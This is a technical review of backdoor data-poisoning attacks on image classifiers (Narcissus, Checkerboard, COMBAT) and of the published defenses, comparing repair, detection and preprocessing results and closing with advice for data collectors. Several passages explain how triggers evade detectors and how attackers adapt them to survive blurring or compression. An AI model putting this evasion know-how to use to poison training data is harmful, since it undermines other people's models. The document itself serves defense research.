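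I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, doesn't depend on finding particular neurons. It looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where the $x_i$ are clean images with correct labels $y_i$, and $C$ limits the size of the pattern $\delta$. The defender first synthesizes the single pattern that makes the model misclassify these images most badly. They then train the model to classify the images correctly with the pattern on them, and repeat both steps. If the model has a backdoor, the synthesized pattern should come to act like the trigger, and the model should unlearn it.

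According to Zeng and colleagues, one round of I-BAU removes most older backdoors of this kind. They ran 100 rounds against Narcissus with each of two optimizers, and the trigger still worked to some degree at the end. I-BAU did better than fine-pruning, but its results fluctuated throughout, and the preprint shows them only as curves. A faulty implementation is unlikely, since Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia helped develop both I-BAU and Narcissus.

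As the rounds went on, some of the synthesized patterns also began to show recognizable features of the training images before the model had fully unlearned the trigger. With the Adam optimizer, these features were clearer and the model lost more accuracy. Zeng and colleagues base their claim that unlearning hurts accuracy before it fully removes the trigger on this observation.

### Whether removal has to cost accuracy

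The four-value classifier shows how this could happen. With its clean weights, $(2, -1, 0.5, -0.5)$, the trigger $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ already has an effect of 0.4, and poisoning doubles it by changing the weights to $(3, -2, 1.5, -1.5)$. A perfect repair would restore the clean weights and leave the effect at 0.4. The smallest further change that removes this effect gives weights of $(1, 0, -0.5, 0.5)$. This halves the largest weight, sets the second to zero and reverses the signs of the other two, so the classifier would become worse at its ordinary task.

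If the trigger is instead $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which has no effect on the clean classifier, repair recovers the clean weights exactly. Poisoning with this trigger gives the weights $(3, 0, -0.5, 0.5)$, and the smallest change that removes the trigger's effect restores $(2, -1, 0.5, -0.5)$.

In this example, a repair lowers accuracy only when it removes the part of the trigger's effect that a clean model also has. Whether this applies to Narcissus depends on how a clean model responds to the amplified trigger, which no published test clearly shows. If a clean model ignores the trigger, a victim could retrain without the 25 images and get an accurate network with no backdoor, and any accuracy lost in a repair would come from the repair method. If a clean model responds to it, Zeng and colleagues' explanation could be right.

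In the fine-pruning test, the model kept both its accuracy and its backdoor at the settings that worked and stopped working altogether at higher learning rates, so this test doesn't show a gradual trade-off either. I-BAU provides better evidence, since accuracy fell as the synthesized patterns came to look more like real objects. But even a clean network has patterns that make it misclassify many images, and I-BAU would find those too. Running it on a clean model and on a BadNets model would show whether the same features appear there. Without that comparison, the evidence for the explanation is a correlation seen with one trigger and one target class.

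### Arbitrary triggers also survive when the poison is scarce

Narcissus may resist fine-tuning partly because it uses so few poisoned images. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models poisoned with arbitrary triggers at several global poison rates. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned on 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the original training data.

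Training all the weights and training only the head, the network's final layer, both worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training set. Training only the head brought attack success rates below 5% for all four attacks tested. Both methods failed at low poison rates. A third method, which replaced the head with a random one, froze it and trained everything else, worked much better. The table shows the attack success rates that remained at a global poison rate of 0.5%, or about 250 images.

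| Attack | No repair | Head only | All weights | New frozen head, other weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, changed labels | 100% | 100% | 99.07% | 7.41% |
| Blend, changed labels | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% | 6.48% |
| Label-consistent poisoning | 100% | 100% | 99.96% | 22.22% |

Min and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents triggered images. In two-dimensional plots of the features for Blend, triggered images formed a separate group when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, but were mixed in with real images of the target class at 1%. The head can learn to ignore a trigger that has its own features and still recognize birds. But when triggered trucks have the same features as real birds, any head that recognizes the birds will also classify the trucks as birds, so removing the backdoor requires changing the layers below the head.

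This resembles what Zeng and colleagues propose for Narcissus, but here the triggers are unrelated to the target class. A small BadNets patch kept a success rate of 99.07% after all the weights were fine-tuned, so the 90.8% that Narcissus kept after fine-pruning does not show that its trigger is unusually persistent. To show that, researchers would have to repair models poisoned with 25 Narcissus images and compare them with repaired models poisoned with an arbitrary trigger that had the same success rate before repair.

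Factors other than the poison rate also affect whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, 2023) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with Blend and fine-tuned the model for 100 rounds on 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training data. The attack's success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, although Min and colleagues found fine-tuning effective against Blend at the same poison rate. The two teams used slightly different networks and different training settings.

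### Repairs that change the network more

Zhu and colleagues looked at the weights to find out why fine-tuning had so little effect. The poisoned model already classified the clean images well, so fine-tuning on them made only small corrections to the weights.

Their remedy, FT-SAM, makes the clean images harder for the network to fit. For each batch the defender first finds a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible, then uses the correction computed at those worse weights to update the original ones:

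$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon).$$

Here $\rho$ limits the change, and $T_w$ contains the absolute values of the weights, so larger weights can change more. If weights of 2 and 0.5 have equal gradients, the first changes 16 times as much as the second. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because the neurons most involved in a backdoor tended to have large weights.

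Using 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.72% after fine-pruning and 5.73% after I-BAU. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%. Part of this rise came from the two clean-label attacks, label-consistent poisoning and SIG, whose models started at only about 84.5%. A model that failed on one of the ten classes would score roughly that, so the attacker had probably poisoned nearly the whole target class, which is very different from poisoning 25 images.

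Feature shift tuning, the method Min and colleagues propose, goes further. The defender replaces the head with random weights and trains the whole network to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\, w \cdot w^{\text{ori}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_2 = \|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2,$$

where $w$ and $w^{\text{ori}}$ are the new and original head weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the length of $w$ is fixed, the penalty depends only on its direction, and it is largest when the new head points the same way as the old one. The new head therefore can't simply relearn the old connection between features and classes, and the layers below have to adapt.

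Ten rounds of feature shift tuning on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images lowered the average attack success rate from 87.81% to 0.52% across 19 combinations of attack and poison rate. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. Min and colleagues report that the method also works with only 50 clean images. It was less reliable on VGG19, an older convolutional network with several layers in its head, where attacks still succeeded 6.18% of the time on average.

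The same tests included I-BAU and a simplified version of FT-SAM. They also included adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes the neurons most sensitive to small, harmful changes in their weights. The table gives the remaining success rates of the two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and global poison rate | No repair | ANP | I-BAU | Simplified FT-SAM | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
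| Label-consistent, 5% | 99.97% | 4.77% | 42.27% | 19.34% | 0.68% |
| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 98.17% | 81.94% | 84.37% | 1.71% |
| SIG, 5% | 99.42% | 1.89% | 84.97% | 1.96% | 0.02% |
| SIG, 0.5% | 93.76% | 1.44% | 37.80% | 61.93% | 0.01% |

I-BAU did poorly in all four rows, so its trouble with Narcissus isn't limited to triggers computed from the target class. The FT-SAM column may understate how well that method works, because Min and colleagues used a smaller amount of clean data than Zhu and colleagues and wrote their own version of FT-SAM, as the original code wasn't yet available.

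Neither team tested Narcissus or COMBAT. Feature shift tuning is the most promising method to try on them, but it may work less well for two reasons. First, the lowest poison rate in its CIFAR-10 tests was 0.3%, or about 150 images, six times as many as in the main Narcissus experiment. Second, if a network learns to respond to the Narcissus trigger from clean bird images alone, the rebuilt features may respond to it again. COMBAT's triggers have little effect on clean models, so its backdoor should be easier to remove without losing accuracy, if the repair changes the right features.

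### Checkerboard after repair

Yang and colleagues applied FT-SAM, ANP and D3 to models poisoned with Checkerboard, and none of them lowered the attack's success rate by even one percentage point. FT-SAM used clean images amounting to 5% of the data. D3 pushes the weights away from their current values, on the assumption that a backdoor works only within a narrow range of weights.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet-100 clean accuracy | ImageNet-100 success |
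|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 95.72% | 69.94% | 83.76% |
| FT-SAM | 94.54% | 94.81% | 69.85% | 83.51% |
| ANP | 94.15% | 95.51% | 68.87% | 83.68% |
| D3 | 93.85% | 95.61% | 68.45% | 84.15% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the network's response to the checkerboard is spread over many neurons, so methods that focus on large weights or sensitive neurons miss it. They consider this explanation plausible but did not measure it.

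These results are weak evidence about how well the same repairs would work on Narcissus, but they weaken the argument that a trigger must share features with the target class to be hard to remove, because the checkerboard is the same for every class. The checkerboard backdoor may be hard to remove because so few images were poisoned, only 20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% of the whole training set on ImageNet-100. But ANP removed SIG, another fixed pattern that covers the whole image, when 0.5% of the whole training set was poisoned. SIG's wave was several times stronger and much coarser than the checkerboard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

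Yang and colleagues tested 19 defenses, but not feature shift tuning. It is the obvious one to add because clean accuracy barely changed in the FT-SAM and ANP tests, which leaves the defender room for a more drastic repair.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data

A victim who fine-tunes a pretrained network on poisoned images starts with features that the attacker did not influence. Yang and colleagues tested this case with three networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, and the transformer Swin-T. They gave each network a new, randomly initialized head and trained all the weights for 100 passes over ImageNet-100. The training data included 520 Checkerboard images, as in the test that trained from scratch.

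| Pretrained network | Clean accuracy | Success at 16/255 | Success at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 82.13% | 96.93% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.19% | 84.51% | 97.68% |
| Swin-T | 80.98% | 79.21% | 91.56% |

The success rates at 16/255 are close to the 83.76% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so pretraining gave the victim no real protection. Although the networks had already learned these 100 classes, a random head gives each class a probability of about 1% at first, so every image, poisoned or not, produces large corrections early in training. The network may learn the trigger then, but Yang and colleagues didn't track when this happens.

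The paper reports no success rates for networks fine-tuned without poison. The checkerboard alone probably doesn't explain the attack's success, because it succeeded only 0.01% of the time on a clean ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same classes. A more important limitation is that the fine-tuning data overlaps with the pretraining data. Developers often fine-tune a network to recognize classes it has never seen, and this experiment doesn't cover that case.

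Arbitrary triggers did worse in similar tests. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin transformer on poisoned Tiny-ImageNet for ten epochs. At poison rates of 0.5% to 5%, only three attacks worked, all of which change the labels. The other attacks they tried had success rates below 20%. On CIFAR-100, SIG reached 40.12% with 1% of the training set poisoned, which is the entire target class. Checkerboard's better results may come from its pattern, but its victim models also trained for ten times as many epochs.

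The same Swin models were easier to repair than the CIFAR-10 models. On Tiny-ImageNet, feature shift tuning with 5% clean data lowered the average attack success rate from 95.41% to 0.19%. Replacing the head with a random one and fine-tuning the whole model without the penalty lowered it to 1.90%, compared with 43.90% on CIFAR-10. However, both methods reduced clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by about five percentage points, a larger loss than on CIFAR-10.

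It is not yet known whether a surrogate-optimized trigger would work as well as Checkerboard on a pretrained network. Zeng and colleagues describe Narcissus as an attack that works on models trained from scratch, and they report no separate test on a pretrained victim model. A useful experiment would compare training all the weights with training only the head. Yang and colleagues didn't try this comparison with Checkerboard either.

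Training only the head could favor the attacker. The features stay fixed, so a trigger that already activates the target class's features will keep activating them. If the victim uses a popular public network, the attacker can download it and compute the trigger on the same features the victim will use. Hidden Trigger, the feature-collision attack by Saha and colleagues, relied on knowing the victim's features and became weaker when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. An optimized trigger might weaken in the same way, or the additional training might help the network learn it, as apparently happens with Narcissus when the victim trains from scratch.

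## Whether defenders can detect the poisoning or block the trigger

The repairs in the previous section start from a model the defender already distrusts. To detect an attack, a defender can examine the trained model, watch the training run or search the training images. The defender can also skip detection and process every image so that a trigger no longer works. Each method assumes something about what backdoors look like, and most of the failures below occur because the trigger doesn't fit that assumption.

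### Searching the model for a shortcut

Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used method, relies on the assumption that a backdoor makes one class easier to reach than the others. For every class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. Getting a model to classify trucks as birds normally takes a large change, but if the trigger is a small patch, changing a few pixels is enough. The pattern for the target class then stands out because it is much smaller than the others.

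Zeng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with 25 Narcissus images, and it flagged no class. They also tried checking how well each candidate trigger works as well as how large it is, an idea from Neural Cleanse's successor TABOR, but that didn't help either.

At 16/255, the Narcissus trigger's total change equals turning about 64 pixels from black to white, compared with at most nine for a 3-by-3-pixel patch, so it might not be small enough to stand out even if the search recovered it exactly. Zeng and colleagues add that the search reconstructs image-wide triggers poorly, and that the patterns it finds for the other classes also cover the whole image.

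Checkerboard evaded Neural Cleanse for the same reason. Yang and colleagues measured anomaly scores of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on ImageNet-100, below the detection threshold of 2. Newer methods did no better. DeBackdoor searches for triggers without access to the model's weights and classifies a model as infected if it finds a pattern that works at least 90% of the time. Its best pattern for the true target class on CIFAR-10 worked 7% of the time.

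MM-BD's failure is more informative because it doesn't assume a small trigger. It looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually wide margin. The target class's maximum margin was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96. The twenty poisoned images evidently taught the network to respond to the checkerboard without making it unusually confident about the target class overall.

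### Watching the loss during training

Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. The defender trains the network for a while, isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and then trains the network to get those images wrong. If the isolated images carry the trigger, this should remove the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues tested a defense that isolates suspicious training images and then makes the network unlearn them. They used CIFAR-10 with 25 images poisoned by the Narcissus attack. The defense isolated 500 images, none of them poisoned. The attack success rate stayed at 98.47%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.54% to 83.27%, presumably because the network was unlearning 500 clean images.

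Only three of the 500 isolated images were birds, although a random 500 would include about 50. The lowest losses evidently belonged to easier classes, and the trigger didn't lower the loss on bird images enough to match them. With 250 poisoned images, the method isolated ten birds, three of them poisoned. Three in ten is a larger share than the 5% of all bird images that carried the trigger, so a defender who ranked losses within each class might do somewhat better. But finding three of the 250 poisoned images was far from enough to stop the attack, which still succeeded 100% of the time.

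The assumption that poisoned images have lower losses than clean ones also failed for Checkerboard. Yang and colleagues found that its poisoned images had similar or higher losses. Anti-Backdoor Learning left the attack's success rate at 97.63% and lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points.

### What a false alarm costs

Other defenders examine the training images one by one. A detector's detection rate, $d$, is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of clean images it flags. If $m$ of $N$ training images carry the trigger, the share of flagged images that are actually poisoned is

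$$\frac{d\,m}{d\,m + f\,(N-m)}.$$

Suppose a detector flags all 20 poisoned images among 50,000, but also flags 1% of the clean images, or about 500. Fewer than 4% of the flagged images are then poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.04%, or one clean image in 2,500.

Deleting 500 random images from CIFAR-10 would barely affect accuracy. False alarms become a problem when they are concentrated in one group, such as unusual birds, or when someone has to review them. In CIFAR-100, 500 images make up an entire class. Reviewers may also be unable to sort the flagged images. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, found that people who looked for clean-label poison did about as well as random selection. The detector would also flag about 500 images in an unpoisoned dataset, so the collector can't tell from the alarms whether an attack took place.

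### Detectors tested on Narcissus

The simplest detector that worked is frequency-based and looks for fine detail that natural photographs rarely contain. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, it caught 100% of the original Narcissus triggers. Its overall accuracy was 98.34%, which implies a false-alarm rate of 3.3% if half the test images were clean. That assumption is probably correct, because it also gives 3.3% for the two other triggers in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the detector would then flag about 1,650 clean images along with the 25 poisoned ones. A smoother Narcissus trigger cut the detection rate to 58.96%, but evasion had a drawback, because Zeng and colleagues tested the smoother trigger's success with 400 poisoned images (a global poison rate of 0.8%) instead of 25.

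Detectors that examine a trained network's response to each image did much worse. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, and six found none of the poisoned images. They included spectral signatures (the filter that Zhao and colleagues used on video clips) and activation clustering, which flagged 34.3% of the clean images.

The small number of poisoned images isn't enough to explain these failures. One of the six, confusion training, trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels should stop the network from learning ordinary features, so that it can fit only the images with triggers. Confusion training found 24 of 25 BadNets images and 23 of 25 Blend images, all of which had changed labels. It also found every image from label-consistent poisoning at a higher poison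 rate, so correct labels alone don't defeat it either. Pan and colleagues argue that the Narcissus trigger is so entangled with the features of the target class that the random labels disrupt the learning of both.

Their own detector, ASSET, tries to make a network treat clean and poisoned images differently. It needs a small set $B$ of trusted images, which don't have to have labels. In simplified form, the defender trains a detector network with weights $\theta$ to solve

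$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \ell_\theta(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \ell_\theta(x),$$

where $\ell_\theta(x)$ is a loss on image $x$ and $S$ is a set of suspicious training images. The first term pushes the loss down on clean images and the second pushes it up on everything in $S$. For clean images the two effects roughly cancel, while nothing counteracts the increase for poisoned ones.

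If $S$ were the whole training set of 50,000 images, 25 poisoned images would be 0.05% of it, and the second term would mostly push up the loss on clean images. ASSET therefore runs a similar procedure inside the first one to select the most suspicious images. Narrowing the set to 1,000 images without losing any of the 25 would raise the poisoned share to 2.5%. Finally, the defender fits a bell curve to the lower half of the losses and flags the images whose losses lie far above it.

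With 1,000 trusted images, ASSET flagged 92% of the Narcissus images (23 of 25) and 0.34% of the clean ones (about 170). Retraining on the remaining data reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.68%, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.9%. As with *SAGE*, the remaining successes could come from the two missed images or from the trigger alone.

Pan and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, ASSET, as well as the poisoned dataset and the trusted images. This attacker added more noise to the poisoned images, which lowered the detection rate to 36% and raised the false-alarm rate to 17.6%. But the noise also weakened the trigger, which succeeded only 25.3% of the time even without a defense. When the attacker guessed the wrong network architecture, ASSET still found every poisoned image. Someone who contributes a few photographs wouldn't normally have any of this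 information.

These are the best published detection results for Narcissus, but several of the researchers also developed the attack, so they were unusually well placed to design a detector for it.

### Where trusted images come from

ASSET's trusted images came from the CIFAR-10 test set. A collector who has only images from strangers has no trusted set and might include a poisoned image by mistake. In the *META-SIFT* study, Zeng and colleagues found that the frequency-based detector caught 99.95% of BadNets images when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

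A low poison rate makes such mistakes less likely. With 25 poisoned images among 50,000, a random sample of 100 is usually entirely clean, but a random sample of 1,000 is entirely clean only 60% of the time. Meta-Sift, the method that the study proposes, is designed to improve on random selection. It divides the dataset so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, assuming that poisoned images differ systematically from clean ones. According to the abstract, it selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks.

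Methods that choose the most typical images of each class can fail badly against Narcissus. One such method uses the trained network to reconstruct a representative image of the class, then selects the training images closest to it. With 10% of the target class poisoned, random selection would give a set that was 90% clean, but this method selected only poisoned images. The result fits the idea that Narcissus moves images further into the target class. It also suggests that a detector could look for suspiciously typical images, though the study doesn't test this.

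### Whether Checkerboard results carry over

ASSET did far worse on Checkerboard. Yang and colleagues gave it 1,000 trusted images, as Pan and colleagues had, but it found only five of 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and flagged 38.53% of the clean ones, more than 19,000. Flagging images at random at that rate would have found about eight of the poisoned images.

PoisonSpot, published in 2025, should have been a stronger test because its developers designed it for clean-label attacks. It compares how each training image changes the network's most sensitive weights with how trusted images change them. Yang and colleagues used 5% of the data as trusted images. PoisonSpot found 5% of the Checkerboard images, with a false-alarm rate of 73.84%. Yang and colleagues couldn't run it on ImageNet-100 because it needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

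PoisonSpot caught one of the 20 poisoned images, while random flagging at the same rate would have caught about 15. A result this far below chance points to something other than a lack of information. Reversing every verdict would have caught 19 of the 20, with a false-alarm rate of 26%. Perhaps Checkerboard images affect the weights less than ordinary images do, or perhaps the method set its thresholds badly in this test. Yang and colleagues report that clean images' scores varied widely, mostly between 0.4 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 means poisoned. They don't state whether the original false-alarm rate of 74% covers the whole training set or only the target class, so the number of clean images wrongly flagged could be about 37,000 or about 3,700.

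It is unclear whether PoisonSpot also fails on optimized triggers, because a detector's performance can depend heavily on the trigger. ASSET found 92% of Narcissus images but 25% of Checkerboard images, with similar numbers of poisoned images. A Narcissus image already looks like a strong example of its class, so its effect on the weights may resemble that of a clean image even more closely. But every poisoned image contains the same trigger, which might leave a recognizable trace in the weights for the target class. Running PoisonSpot on 25 Narcissus images would answer the question.

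### Blurring and compressing images

Preprocessing doesn't require the defender to find anything. Blurring, for example, weakens the checkerboard by averaging neighboring pixels.

Along each direction, a 3 by 3 Gaussian blur gives the center pixel weight $a$ and each neighbor weight $b$, with $a + 2b = 1$. A checkerboard has the opposite sign at both neighbors, so blurring in both directions multiplies its strength by $(a-2b)^2$. For a blur of width $\sigma = 1$, $a \approx 0.45$ and $b \approx 0.27$, which leaves about 1% of the trigger. The table compares this calculation with the success rates that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, using 20 poisoned images and the usual test-time trigger strength of 10/255. The mean filters replace each pixel with the unweighted average of its neighborhood.

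| Filter | Checkerboard strength left (calculated) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 33% | 94.29% | 95.97% |
| Mean, 3×3 | 11% | 93.00% | 65.07% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 2$ | 8% | 92.47% | 0.85% |
| Mean, 5×5 | 4% | 88.41% | 1.18% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | 1% | 93.08% | 0.67% |

The attack works only when at least a ninth of the trigger is left. The best blur blocked the attack but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points from the 94.55% measured without a filter. Removing only the very finest frequencies blocked the attack equally well without lowering clean accuracy. In one setting, the attack's success rate was 0.55% and clean accuracy was 94.90%.

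JPEG compression also discards fine detail. At three quality settings from 50 to 85, it kept the attack's success rate below 1%, with clean accuracy between 89.73% and 92.41%. At a quality of 95, the attack still succeeded 44.77% of the time. On ImageNet-100, the same three settings reduced success to 0.21% or less, with clean accuracy of 68.00% to 69.53%, compared with 69.94% without compression.

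An attacker can respond with a coarser checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks. Each pixel then has one neighbor of each sign along its row and along its column, so the neighbors cancel and the blur multiplies the trigger by $a^2$. For $\sigma = 1$, that leaves 20% of the trigger instead of 1%. Yang and colleagues combined this trigger with 100 poisoned images instead of 20 and got a success rate of 70.84% despite the blur, or 99.84% with the trigger doubled at test time. Against JPEG at a quality of 75, the rates were 23.87% and 94.64%. They changed the pattern and the number of images together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. As with the smoother Narcissus trigger, evading the defense requires poisoning several times as many images.

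Yang and colleagues tried to remove a known checkerboard trigger by measuring how much of it each image contained and subtracting that amount, but the attack still succeeded 50.04% of the time on CIFAR-10. This is puzzling because, if adding the trigger raises the measured amount by exactly the trigger's strength, subtraction makes the triggered image and its clean original identical. The network would then have to classify them the same way. The only exceptions are pixels that the trigger would have pushed below 0 or above 255. Those pixels would have to account for all of the remaining success, which seems like a lot for a trigger of 10/255.

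Some detectors inspect the images sent to a trained model instead of altering them. FREAK, which Hammoud and colleagues designed for triggers with fine detail, caught 49.05% of the inputs with the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 13.86% of clean inputs, so rejecting every flagged input would block about one clean input in seven.

### Preprocessing against a surrogate-optimized trigger

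*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi et al., 2025) compared several defenses on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned by Narcissus. Friendly Noise adds a little noise to every image, while EPIC drops suspicious images. The others try to produce a clean version of each image. PureGen (Bhat, Jiang et al., 2024) uses a generative model to move the image in many small random steps toward what the model has learned natural images look like. PureVQ-GAN compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code.

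| Defense | Attack success rate (± standard deviation) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% (± 33.60) | 94.89% |
| EPIC | 27.31% (± 34.00) | 82.20% |
| Friendly Noise | 8.32% (± 22.30) | 91.01% |
| JPEG compression | 1.78% (± 1.17) | 92.94% |
| PureGen, diffusion model | 1.64% (± 0.82) | 90.99% |
| PureGen, energy-based model | 1.39% (± 0.80) | 92.92% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 1.64% (± 0.91) | 94.61% |

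JPEG compression, by far the simplest method in the table, did about as well as the generative models. It lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points and needed no trusted images. The generative models may not need trusted images either, since Branch and colleagues trained theirs on the poisoned dataset, and Bhat and colleagues report that PureGen still works when its own training data contains poison.

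The large standard deviations for Friendly Noise and EPIC mean that the attack worked well in some runs, even though the averages don't show it. A defender trains a model once, so their result could be much worse than the average.

These figures are best treated as provisional. Without a defense, the attack succeeded only 43.95% of the time, close to the 50% that Yu and colleagues measured with 500 images and no amplification. Branch and colleagues give the test-time trigger the same limit as the training trigger, so they probably didn't amplify it. JPEG might leave more of a trigger at three times the strength. The comparison also comes from a group that includes PureGen's developers, and the paper cites unrelated work for EPIC and Friendly Noise.

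The claims about PureVQ-GAN's image quality are also hard to accept. It encodes each image as 64 entries, each chosen from 512 possibilities, which takes 576 bits, or 72 bytes. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes. Yet Branch and colleagues report that the redrawn images are nearly identical to the originals, with a typical error of no more than about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. A 72-byte code could hardly preserve that much detail. Even if it did, a copy that close to a poisoned image would also preserve most of a trigger of strength 16.

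None of these studies blurred images with a Narcissus trigger. Blurring should help against the original version, since the frequency-based detector found so much fine detail in it. But COMBAT filters and blurs its triggers while computing them, so preprocessing may do little against triggers designed that way.

### What a data collector could use now

JPEG compression at a quality of about 75 to 85 is the most practical first step, provided the collector applies it to both the training images and every input to the finished model. It takes little compute and doesn't require knowing which images are poisoned. On the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, these settings lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

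A collector with plenty of data can add the frequency-based detector and delete whatever it flags, without manually reviewing thousands of images. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, most classes would still have enough images, but the collector should check how many each class loses.

ASSET is worth running if 1,000 trusted images are available, because a collector may be able to tell when it has failed. It flagged about 190 images in the Narcissus test but more than 19,000, over a third of the dataset, in the Checkerboard test. Even without knowing the false-alarm rate, a collector can see that this is too many and should discard the result rather than the images. Several detectors flagged fewer than 100 images in the Narcissus test and missed all the poison, so a short list doesn't prove that detection worked.

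A clean report from Neural Cleanse or Anti-Backdoor Learning shouldn't count as evidence that a dataset is safe from these attacks. The most useful missing experiment is to test JPEG compression and ASSET, separately and together, against the smoother Narcissus trigger and COMBAT, because an attacker who expects preprocessing would choose a trigger of that kind.
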